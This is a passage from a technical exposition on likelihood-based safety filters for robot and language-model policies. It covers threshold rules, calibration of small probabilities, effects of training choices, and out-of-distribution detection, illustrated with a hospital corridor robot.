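Two of the paper's examples, both at temperature 3, show how the cut-off changes. In a sentence about rainbows, the most likely word is "light" at 34.4%, and the rule removes "water" at 3.4%. In a fight scene, the most likely word has a probability of only 11.9%, so the rule keeps "seemed" at 2.3%, even though that is lower than the probability of "water" in the first example.

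Min-p is meant to produce text that is both coherent and varied. Nguyen and colleagues reported gains in both, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. The original study had left out the human ratings for plain sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 comparisons on the ratings from the high-diversity setting, six of them against plain sampling, and only one advantage for min-p survived a correction for multiple testing. They also tested nine models on school mathematics problems and found that min-p performed about the same as other methods when all were tuned equally. The case for a relative threshold over simpler rules is therefore weak even for coherence.

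Absolute and relative rules remain standard in text generation. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines both and gives the usual reason for removing unlikely tokens: low probability tends to go with gaps in what the model has learned. The same reason motivated the Atari study.

### Continuous actions

So far each action has had a probability, but if the robot chooses a speed from a continuous range, each exact speed has probability zero. The policy instead gives a *density*, which is probability per unit of speed. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stores a log density with each action the robot executes. A density can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive, and both values depend on the unit of speed.

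Suppose the reference policy's speeds follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.1. The same cut-off of log 0.01 = −4.61 then gives three different filters:

| Unit | Log density at the mean | Speeds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Metres per second | 1.38 | 0.65 to 1.35 m/s |
| Centimetres per second | −3.22 | 0.83 to 1.17 m/s |
| Millimetres per second | −5.52 | none |

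The general rule for changing variables multiplies the density by the rate at which the old variable changes with the new one. *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Karunasena and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule to build a policy. Going from metres to centimetres divides the density by 100 and subtracts 4.61 from its logarithm, which is as large as the difference between the logarithms of 1 and ε.

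A relative rule avoids this problem because the factor of 100 cancels. With τ = 0.3, the robot may travel between 0.84 and 1.16 metres per second in any of the three units. The ratios do change if the new variable is not proportional to the old one, as when the action is described by its stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. The builder can also divide the speeds into bins and compute real probabilities. The bin around the mean has a probability of 0.20 if it is 0.05 metres per second wide and 0.04 if it is 0.01 wide, so ε only has a meaning together with a bin width. Whichever form the builder picks, the specification has to state the variable and its unit.

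### Actions with several parts

A policy controlling a robot arm chooses a movement for every joint at once. If each joint can move up, move down or stay still, N joints give 3^N combined actions, and the probability of any one of them shrinks as N grows. Suppose the policy chooses a typical movement for each of ten joints, independently and with probability 0.6. The combined action has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.006, so a threshold of 0.01 would block it even though each movement is typical.

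*An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (Beeson, Ireland and Montana, 2024) applies the relative rule of batch-constrained Q-learning to each part of an action separately, with one imitation model per part. The threshold then means the same thing for any number of joints, and a combination that never appears in the recordings can pass if each of its parts appears there. In simulated mazes and robots, this worked reasonably well on most data. It did poorly on mixtures in which only 10% of the records came from an expert and many came from random play, perhaps because a model that imitates the whole mixture is a poor guide to what the expert would do.

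Separate thresholds can't detect a dangerous combination of ordinary parts. Beeson and colleagues give drug interactions as an example of where treating the parts separately breaks down. In the hospital corridor, say porters turn sharply in 20% of cases and drive at full speed in 70%, but never do both at once, because the robot would tip over. Each part passes, and so would their product of 0.14. A model that predicts the parts in sequence can do better:

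π(turn, speed | s) = π(turn | s) × π(speed | s, turn).

If the turn is sharp, the second factor, the probability of full speed given that turn, should be close to zero, so a threshold on each factor blocks the combination. The order in which the model predicts the parts determines which part's probability falls below its threshold.

### Commands made of text

Language models also predict one token at a time, and some control machines or software by writing commands. To score a command that another policy proposed, the program feeds it to the reference model, reads the probability of each token given those before it, and adds the logarithms of these probabilities. This requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

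Long commands get low scores because their token probabilities are multiplied together. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a command of 20 tokens scores 0.0115 and passes ε = 0.01, while one of 21 tokens scores 0.0092 and fails. Averaging the log probability over the tokens removes this penalty but can hide a single improbable token. A command with 19 tokens at 0.95 and one, perhaps the ward number, at 0.001 gets the same average as if every token had a probability of 0.67, so it scores higher than a harmless command whose tokens all have 0.6.

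Different strings can also name the same action. Suppose the model divides the 0.015 for reversing among "reverse" at 0.006, "back up" at 0.005 and "move backwards" at 0.004. Each string falls below 0.01, so a filter that scores strings forbids an action that it should allow. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, define the probability of an action as a sum over everything that means the same:

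π(a|s) = the sum, over all token sequences that mean a, of the product of their token probabilities.

The sum must include different ways of splitting the same string into tokens. If the rule compares each action's probability with that of the most likely action, leaving terms out can also let unsafe actions through. Suppose the model gives continuing a probability of 0.70, split evenly over ten wordings, and the ward has a single wording at 0.005. The ward's ratio to the most likely string is 0.071, which passes τ = 0.05, but its ratio to the most likely action is 0.007, which does not.

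If the robot accepts only a short list of commands, the program can score every command and divide each score by the total. For longer commands, Fujikawa and colleagues use a grammar of permitted formats. At each step, they set the probability of any token the grammar disallows to zero and rescale the rest. When only one legal command begins with "enter", each token after "enter" gets a probability of 1, so the extra tokens don't lower the command's probability.

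Rescaling can let an unlikely action through the filter. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.98 to asking a nurse for help, which is not on the list of commands, and 0.01 each to "wait" and "enter ward". Rescaling raises the probability of entering the ward to 0.5. The filter should record the legal commands' total probability before rescaling and treat a very small total as a warning. The grammar made hardly any difference in Fujikawa and colleagues' experiments, but they compared the overall behaviour of 100 language models, while a filter depends on the exact score of one action.

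### Diffusion and flow policies

Many recent robot policies never compute an action's probability. A *diffusion* or *flow* policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action through a series of small corrections. Sampling an action this way is easy, but computing its probability is harder because it depends on all the random starting points and corrections that could have led to that action.

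For flow policies, the exact log-likelihood of an action is the log density of its random starting point minus the rate at which the flow spreads neighbouring points apart, summed along the path to the action. *ReinFlow* (2025) points out that this sum has to be approximated in steps and the spreading rate estimated by random sampling. Robots use few steps to get actions quickly, which increases the approximation error. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) starts from a comparable formula for diffusion policies, an integral over noise levels, and reports high variance when evaluating it in its original form.

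Other work replaces the probability with something easier to compute. *π_RL* (2025), which trains robot policies that take images and instructions, uses the joint probability of the whole sequence of corrections. That suits training, where the policy has just generated the sequence, but an action from an outside planner comes without one, so a safety filter would have to construct one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the policy's training loss on the action instead, because the loss is proportional to a lower bound on the log probability. *π∗0.6* (2025) also uses a lower bound for the continuous part of its robot's actions, and adds ordinary token probabilities for the parts the model writes as text.

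If a lower bound on an action's log probability is above the cut-off, log ε, the true value is too, and the filter can allow the action. A lower bound below the cut-off is inconclusive because the true value may still be above it, so forbidding the action may be a false block. Chen and colleagues also compute an upper bound, and average the two to train a policy that allocates emergency vehicles. A filter could instead use the bounds separately, allowing the action when the lower bound is above the cut-off, forbidding it when the upper bound is below, and otherwise calling the result undecided. With bounds of −5.2 and −4.1 and a cut-off of −4.61, the action is undecided, and the builder has to choose in advance whether the filter blocks such actions. Random sampling adds error to both bounds, so a result close to the cut-off should also count as undecided. To decide whether an allocation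 is valid, Chen and colleagues use a separate checker rather than the likelihood. It tests each proposed action against rules such as a limit on how far apart two police vehicles may be.

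## Checking that small probabilities are accurate

Even if a program computes log π(a|s) exactly, the filter can block the wrong actions if training gave the policy the wrong probabilities. With ε = 0.01, the filter should block cutting through the ward if porters do it 0.5% of the time, but allow it if they do it 2% of the time. Whether they continue 70% or 72% of the time hardly matters, because both are far above the threshold. The most common measure of calibration examines only the most likely action, so it can miss errors in the small probabilities that determine what the filter blocks.

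### What the usual measure leaves out

To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), an evaluator finds the policy's most likely action in each of a set of states not used in training, then sorts the states into bins by that action's probability. For each bin, the evaluator compares the average probability with the share of states in which the demonstrator took the action. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of states in each bin. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes calibration of only the top action as slightly weaker but more practical than full calibration, which requires every action's probability to match how often that action is taken.

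A likelihood filter can allow and forbid the wrong actions even when the policy's ECE is zero. Suppose a policy has learned the corridor correctly except that it swaps the probabilities of two actions, giving the ward shortcut 0.08 and waiting 0.005. Its ECE in this state is zero because it gives the most likely action, continuing, a probability of 0.70, and the porters continue 70% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the filter allows the ward shortcut and forbids waiting.

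Measures that include every probability can miss the same error. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pools the probabilities of all the tokens a language model could write next. It follows one model through training using ten bins of equal width, so all probabilities up to 0.1 share a bin. In the corridor, that bin would hold the probabilities of waiting, reversing and the ward. These average 0.033 with or without the swap, so the measured error would still be zero. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) had warned that a straightforward ECE over every word in the vocabulary is not informative.

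Calculating the error separately for each action would expose the swap, but this requires enough examples of every action. Liu and colleagues found that in a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the tokens never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times.

### A check near the threshold

The filter needs a narrower test that covers only probabilities near its cut-off. The builder sets some recordings aside before training. After training, the builder computes the policy's log probability for every available action in each state of those recordings, including actions the demonstrator didn't take. The builder groups the state-action pairs with probabilities near the cut-off into bins of equal width on the log scale, so that 0.005 and 0.05 fall in different bins. Adding up the predicted probabilities in each bin gives the expected number of times the demonstrator took those actions,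 which the builder compares with the actual count.

Suppose the hospital's recordings give these results, with each bin covering a factor of two:

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Expected count | Actual count | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 to 0.005 | 8,000 | 29 | 31 | 0.004 |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 6,000 | 42 | 95 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 5,000 | 70 | 22 | 0.004 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 4,000 | 112 | 109 | 0.027 |

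With ε = 0.01, the filter forbids actions with predicted probabilities between 0.005 and 0.01, although porters take them in 1.6% of cases. It allows actions between 0.01 and 0.02, although porters take them in only 0.4% of cases. These errors almost cancel over the whole table, where the expected count is 253 and the actual count is 257, so a single wide bin would make the probabilities look nearly perfect. Sorting the pairs by action may show the cause. For example, the policy might underestimate the probability of reversing and overestimate the probability of turning into side rooms.

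If the decisions are independent, a count expected to be 42 has a standard deviation of about √42, or 6.5, so chance doesn't explain a count of 95. But decisions from the same trip tend to be alike, so the builder should estimate the variation by resampling whole trips.

The amount of data limits how small a probability anyone can check. Keeping the random error to about 10% takes an expected count of 100, which requires 10,000 pairs at a probability of 0.01 and a million at 0.0001. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample of n cases almost always contains no example of an event much rarer than 1/n, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops estimates of probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and scoring rules for judging those estimates.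 Those are probabilities that a model will produce a particular output, so they don't tell a builder how often a porter would take the same action.

A policy can also pass the check and fail in an emergency. The policy that couldn't recognise a person stepping out gave hard braking a probability of 0.003 in every corridor state, and it passed because porters brake hard in 0.3% of those states. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a predictor that always outputs the average is perfectly calibrated. Repeating the check on only the states that contain a known hazard reveals the problem. When a person is in the way, this policy still gives hard braking a probability of 0.003, but porters brake hard every time.

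An experiment with known probabilities suggests that models often get small probabilities wrong. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a language model on 1.5 million real sentences and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute the probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models underestimated the probabilities of these sentences, especially the rarest ones, and overestimated the probabilities of sentences that the researchers had deliberately garbled. A filter with these errors would block unusual but sensible actions and let some senseless ones through.

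One model's error on its training sentences fell to about zero after five passes through the data, but its error on new sentences remained. The check therefore has to use recordings the policy has never seen. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) suggests that progress will be slow because larger datasets keep introducing new phenomena that occur only once.

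### Training choices that raise small probabilities

*Label smoothing* is a training technique that mixes each recorded choice with an even spread over all the options. For a smoothing rate β and K options, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, write the target for each option as

(1 − β) × (1 if the demonstrator chose it, otherwise 0) + β/K.

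Over many recordings of one state, an option's average target is (1 − β) times its frequency, plus β/K. The training loss is lowest when the policy's probability equals this average. With β = 0.1 and five actions, an action that nobody demonstrated gets a probability of 0.1/5 = 0.02, so a filter with ε = 0.01 never blocks it. The ward's probability rises from 0.005 to 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.0245. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, the same smoothing adds only 0.000002 to each token's target.

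Designers use smoothing to curb overconfidence, but it can improve ECE while stopping the filter from working. Suppose that without smoothing the policy would give continuing a probability of 0.75. Smoothing lowers this to about 0.695, so the difference from the porters' 0.70 shrinks from 0.05 to 0.005. But smoothing also puts every action above the threshold, so the filter blocks nothing.

A builder who knows β can recover the original probability by subtracting β/K from the policy's probability and dividing the result by 1 − β, which turns the ward's 0.0245 back into 0.005. This increases the relative error, so if the policy is off by 0.001, the error is 4% of the smoothed value but 22% of the recovered one.

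Temperature changes small probabilities differently. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the ward's probability from 0.005 to 0.04. Random exploration also makes rare actions more likely. If the demonstrator is a program that picks one of the five actions at random 20% of the time, it takes the ward with probability 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2/5 = 0.044.

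| Change | Ward's probability | Visible in the tail check? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | (accurate) |
| Label smoothing, β = 0.1 | 0.0245 | yes |
| Temperature 2 | 0.040 | yes |
| Random moves in the recordings | 0.044 | no |

The check can't detect exploration because the demonstrator did enter the ward 4.4% of the time. If the log records which moves were random, the builder can remove them before training. Otherwise the threshold has to exceed the 0.04 probability that random moves alone give every action.

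Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn more reward, and designers often add an *entropy bonus* that rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions. If the bonus has weight α, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected future reward. An action whose Q is 5 lower than the best action's is then 0.0067 times as likely as the best action at α = 1, and 0.082 times as likely at α = 2. A relative threshold of 0.05 would forbid the action at α = 1 but allow it at α = 2.

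### Why reward training changes what a probability means

A policy trained by imitation estimates action frequencies because its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match them, as in the corridor recordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for language models. They group answers that mean the same thing and show that a model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on that confidence alone would lower the loss. They also argue, without a full proof, that training removes miscalibration when the adjustment that would correct it is easy to learn.

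Reinforcement learning has no such penalty. Without a bonus, it maximises the expected reward, the sum of π(a)Q(a) over the actions. If continuing is worth 10 and slowing down is worth 9.9, moving probability from slowing down to continuing always raises this sum, even though the two actions are almost equally good.

One common kind of update multiplies each probability by exp(ηQ), where η is the step size, and rescales. With η = 1, each update multiplies the ratio of slowing down to continuing by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. Starting from the porters' 0.20 and 0.70, the ratio falls from 0.286 to 0.0019 after 50 updates. If continuing has the highest value, the policy's entropy shrinks towards zero and the filter forbids slowing down under both kinds of threshold, even though slowing down is safe and only 1% less rewarding. With the same porters' behaviour but an entropy bonus of weight 1,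 the ratio would settle at 0.905 and the filter would allow slowing down.

If the ward shortcut earns the most reward, the same process gives it nearly all the probability, so the filter needs the frozen copy from before reward training.

### Measurements in language models

The best evidence on this difference comes from language models, because developers usually train them first to predict text and then to give answers people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each mathematics or trivia question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped those that meant the same. They then compared the largest group's share with how often its answer was right. Nearly all the models trained only to predict text, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Asking them to reason step by step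 made them underconfident on mathematics. Models given further training were often overconfident.

The researchers could compare training stages in one model family. The original Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that developers had then trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

But imitation does not always preserve calibration. Huang and colleagues found that models became overconfident on a multiple-choice exam after fine-tuning on example answers, which they attribute partly to the exam differing from the fine-tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration in every language tested, including those unlikely to appear in the tuning data. The results are consistent with each other if imitation gives accurate frequencies only for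 situations like the recorded ones, which is also a condition of Nakkiran and colleagues' argument.

The way a program presents an action to the model may also affect the action's probability. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), fine-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. If this carries over to token probabilities, a filter that inserts a planner's command as the model's own text could overestimate the command's probability. The tail check should therefore use the same format as the running filter.

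These studies compare confidence in an answer with whether it is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues also used only 50 samples per question, which is too few to measure a probability of 0.01 because the smallest nonzero frequency they can give is 0.02. The studies are good evidence for choosing an imitation-trained reference policy, but not for assuming that its small probabilities are accurate.

### Measurements in robot policies

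*Vision-language-action models* are robot policies built on models that interpret images and text. Some output each movement as a series of tokens, so the probabilities they assign are easy to read. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested 22 combinations of model and task suite, with 500 simulated trials each. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the robot first moved, and compared this confidence with how often the robot completed the task. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The highest error came from OpenVLA on a suite where it succeeded 53% of the time.

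The error also varied by up to a factor of two between the parts of an action, such as a wrist rotation and the gripper's movement. A single threshold may therefore be too strict for some parts and too lax for others.

When Zollo and Zemel rephrased OpenVLA's instruction without changing its meaning, the model's first movement, ignoring the gripper, exactly matched the original in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite. Averaging the model's confidence over 20 rephrasings lowered ECE on one suite from 0.088 to 0.053. A filter could average an action's probability in the same way, so that the instruction's wording is less likely to push it across the threshold.

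But task success is a different target from how often the demonstrator chose each action. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a robot whose gripper is empty while its arm moves. If the experts opened and closed the gripper at random, an accurate imitator gives each option a probability of 0.5 even when success is certain. Conversely, Zollo and Zemel note that a policy may be sure of its next movement after it has already failed irreversibly. ECE against task success therefore doesn't show whether a policy's small probabilities are accurate.

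Developers can train a policy's probabilities to predict success, but this makes the policy a worse reference for the filter. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) adjusted OpenVLA to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed ones. A failed attempt had lower confidence than a successful one in about 45% of comparisons before the change, slightly worse than chance, and in about 73% after it. Task success fell from 58% to 55%. The adjusted probabilities depend partly on outcomes, so they no longer estimate only what the demonstrators did.

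### What recalibration can repair

*Recalibration* leaves the policy unchanged and fits a correction to its probabilities on separate recordings. The usual method, *temperature scaling*, chooses the temperature that makes the recorded actions most likely. It works perfectly if the policy is uniformly too sharp. Suppose training has squared and rescaled the porters' frequencies, so that continuing has probability 0.91 and reversing has 0.0004. A temperature of 2 restores all five original frequencies.

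Temperature scaling can't undo label smoothing. For the smoothed corridor policy, the best temperature is about 0.84, which raises the probability of continuing from 0.65 to 0.72 but leaves the probability of the ward action at 0.014, still above the threshold. Common actions have the most influence on the fitted temperature, so the small probabilities in the tail can stay wrong even after the overall error has fallen. After recalibrating, the builder needs to repeat the tail check on recordings that weren't used for the recalibration.

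Fitting a separate correction to each kind of action is more flexible. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate two-parameter curve (Platt scaling) to each part of a robot's action. This consistently had a lower error than one curve for all parts across 1,000 random splits of the trials, with 20% used for fitting and 80% for testing. Their curves predict task success, whereas the builder of a likelihood filter would fit whether the demonstrator took the action, using state-action pairs near the threshold. A correction shared by every action in a state usually keeps their order, so it can't fix a policy that ranks the ward above waiting. Separate corrections can fix that ranking if each action has enough recordings.

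For continuous quantities such as speed, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) defines what it means for forecasts of extreme values to be reliable. It reports that no methods for recalibrating the tails of forecasts existed at the time.

A correction that uses only the score cannot account for a situation missing from the calibration recordings. Suppose the policy gives reversing a probability of 0.015 both by day and by night, and all the recordings come from the day, when this is accurate. At night, staff park beds behind the robot and porters never reverse. The correction receives 0.015 in both cases and returns the same number, so the filter allows the robot to back into the beds. The score also gives no warning that it is inaccurate at night, because a single policy's confidence is not designed to capture uncertainty about the policy itself, as Keller, Bloße and colleagues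 (2026) explain in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*.

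## Checking which states and actions the data covered

To find gaps like the missing night recordings, the builder has to check how much data a small probability is based on before trusting it. If the recordings contain a state many times but never a certain action in it, the builder can judge that gap by counting examples. This doesn't work when the robot is in a state unlike anything in the recordings, because there are no similar examples to count.

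### Counting when the state is familiar

Suppose porters take an action with true probability p whenever they are in a certain state, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that n visits to the state contain no example of the action is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an action never appears in a state's recordings, ruling out a frequency of 0.01 for it takes about 300 visits to that state, and ruling out 0.0001 takes about 30,000. With only 50 visits, the upper bound on the action's frequency is about 0.06. A policy that gives the action a probability of 0.002 in that state may be right, but 50 visits are too few to confirm it.

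If the action does occur, the bound rises to about 4.7/n after one occurrence, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. Porters took the ward shortcut five times in 1,000 decisions, so its upper bound is 0.0105. That is just above the filter's 1% threshold, so even 1,000 decisions are not enough to rule out that porters take the shortcut 1% of the time.

Each bound covers one action in one state. A builder who checks 1,000 state-action pairs should expect up to 50 of the bounds to be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 hold, the builder can replace 0.05 with 0.05/1,000 in the formula. This raises the bound from 3/n to 9.9/n, and the number of visits needed from 300 to about 990.

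Decisions from one trip tend to be alike, so the builder should count separate trips rather than individual decisions. Otherwise, a robot that stores ten decisions a second would reach 300 visits in half a minute.

Camera images never repeat exactly, so the builder must also decide which states count as the same. A broad group such as "moving along the corridor" reaches 300 visits quickly, but it can contain too few examples of the case that matters. If a person steps out in 3 of every 1,000 corridor moments, the recordings need about 100,000 corridor moments to include 300 with a person in the way.

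### When the state is new

When a state is unlike any in the recordings, the policy's probabilities depend on which recorded states produce similar values inside the network. The probabilities can be concentrated on a few actions or spread across many.

Suppose a fire starts at the far end of the corridor. The recordings contain no fires, but they contain evening sun through the end window, and the network responds to both orange glows in much the same way. Porters nearly always continue when the sun is low, so the policy assigns a probability of 0.90 to continuing, 0.06 to slowing down, 0.03 to waiting, 0.006 to entering the ward and 0.004 to reversing. With ε = 0.01, the filter blocks the robot from reversing away from the fire but allows it to drive on.

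Next, suppose the hospital moves the robot to a new building with the same floor and handrails, but a descending staircase where the old corridor continued. The policy still assigns continuing a probability of 0.70, so the filter lets the robot drive off the top step. More recordings from the old building would not prevent either error.

The network misses the staircase because training only encourages features that help predict the porters' actions. In a building without stairs, telling a top step from flat floor doesn't improve any prediction. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrated this with an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. They tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far each picture's features were from those of the training images. A dog scored as more unusual than a familiar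 image in only 53.7% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

The entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread, isn't a reliable warning either. It is 0.69 at a familiar junction where porters turn left half the time and right half the time, but only 0.42 in front of the fire. Li and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, which may split their probability between labels for a familiar image but assign a high probability to the wrong label for a new one.

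The spread of a policy's sampled actions can still track data coverage by accident. Keller and colleagues measured this spread for a single robot policy on ten tasks. When seven of the tasks had no demonstrations, tasks with fewer demonstrations tended to have a larger spread, with a correlation of 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21.

### Why a density model doesn't settle it

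One remedy is to train a second model on the states and distrust the filter wherever that model gives a low density, but density models can also give high densities to unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a density model on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than the kind of photograph it had learned from.

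The results are in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 log density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464, and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the log density averaged about 3,300 bits higher for house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher densities to house numbers, and stopping the training early didn't prevent this. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to animals and vehicles.

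*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data. If smoke turned the robot's camera image a uniform grey, the image would be simpler than any picture of a corridor, so a density model might rate it as very familiar.

An image unlike those in the data can still have a higher density than ordinary images. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is close to 3,072 for an ordinary image and 0 for a blank image, in which every value is average. The blank image's log density is therefore about 1,536 nats higher, although the data contain practically nothing like it.

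*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging inputs whose log likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. In the bell-curve example, the log density of ordinary images has a standard deviation of about 39, so this test would easily catch the blank image. The test also caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from the year before.

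*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a density depends on the variables used to describe the state, just as the density of an action depends on the unit of speed. Better training can't remove this dependence. Suppose the robot's distance from the nearest person is spread evenly between 0.1 and 10 metres. Measured by distance, every state has the same density. If the builder describes the same recorded states by closeness, 1/distance, the change-of-variables rule multiplies each density by the distance squared. The state 0.1 metres from a person then has a density 10,000 times lower than the state 10 metres away.

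Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of variables can reverse any ranking by density. It can also make the density equal everywhere, which makes the two-sided test fail too. Other researchers had blamed the 2018 result on errors in the models, assuming that familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because even the slightest random noise in the pixels makes the two sets overlap.

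One solution is to divide the density by a second density that describes what unfamiliar states might look like. Changing the variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But choosing the second density requires guessing how unfamiliar states are distributed, and the guess may leave some out, for example by including smoke but not staircases.

### What newer novelty scores can detect

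More recent work suggests that the choice of variables matters most in practice too. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) found that a modern diffusion model trained on pixels still assigns higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. The researchers then trained diffusion models on features computed by pretrained image networks, and compared a large set of everyday photographs with four other collections. With features from a network called DINOv2, the familiar image had a higher likelihood than the unfamiliar one in 93% of comparisons on average. With features from another network, MAE, the average was 64%, and on one collection the figure was 41%, worse than guessing.

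A much simpler score, the distance to the nearest training images, also reached 93% with DINOv2. Good features therefore seem to matter more than a good density model. Even with DINOv2, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 32% of unfamiliar ones. If a robot's novelty check performed like that, it would miss about a third of new situations.

Better features don't remove the need to guess what might go wrong. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the features most useful for a particular set of new images improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average, but features chosen for one set worked less well on others. Other proposals change the score. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) combines scores from the layers of a partly trained model and reports that this mostly beats the fully trained model. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric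 for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers. It compares responses from many parts of the model, but it tests batches of inputs, while a filter has to judge one state at a time.

Keller and colleagues built a coverage score for robots from a policy's features. With a single recorded observation, the score is roughly 1 − k², where k is a similarity that falls from 1 to 0 as the current observation moves away from the recorded one. A similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. With many recorded observations, the formula also accounts for overlap between them.

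The score can detect new combinations of familiar parts. When the researchers gave the robot an instruction from another task, which named objects that weren't in the scene, one version of the score distinguished these cases from normal ones in 93% of comparisons and another did so in nearly 100%. But one of these versions did no better than guessing when the robot's reported position was wrong by three centimetres.

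In the same study, the number of demonstrations per task correlated with task success at 0.82, against 0.77 for the best learned score. A builder who can list the robot's situations should therefore start by counting the demonstrations of each, and use a novelty score for situations that nobody thought to list. A high novelty score does not necessarily mean danger, since mild image noise raised some of the scores without any observed loss of success.

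### Taking the lowest plausible probability

A novelty score can show that a state is new, but not which actions the demonstrator would still consider there. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) addresses both questions by keeping many models of the demonstrator instead of one. Its imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator for help.

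Each model π starts with a prior weight w(π), and the weights add up to one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if

its weight ≥ α × (the total weight of all models ranked at or above it),

where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each action, the imitator then computes

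m(a) = the minimum of π(a|s) over the models it has kept.

It takes action a with probability m(a), and asks the demonstrator to choose with probability 1 − Σ m(a).

Suppose three models fit the corridor recordings and differ only in their predictions in front of the fire. Model A treats the glow as sunlight, B as an obstacle and C as a reason to leave through the ward. Their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 0.2, the imitator drops C, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three.

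| Action | A | B | C | Weighted average | Minimum, α = 0.2 | Minimum, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.557 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Slow down | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Wait | 0.030 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Reverse | 0.004 | 0.595 | 0.100 | 0.191 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Ward | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.800 | 0.085 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
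| Ask for help | | | | | 0.851 | 0.911 |

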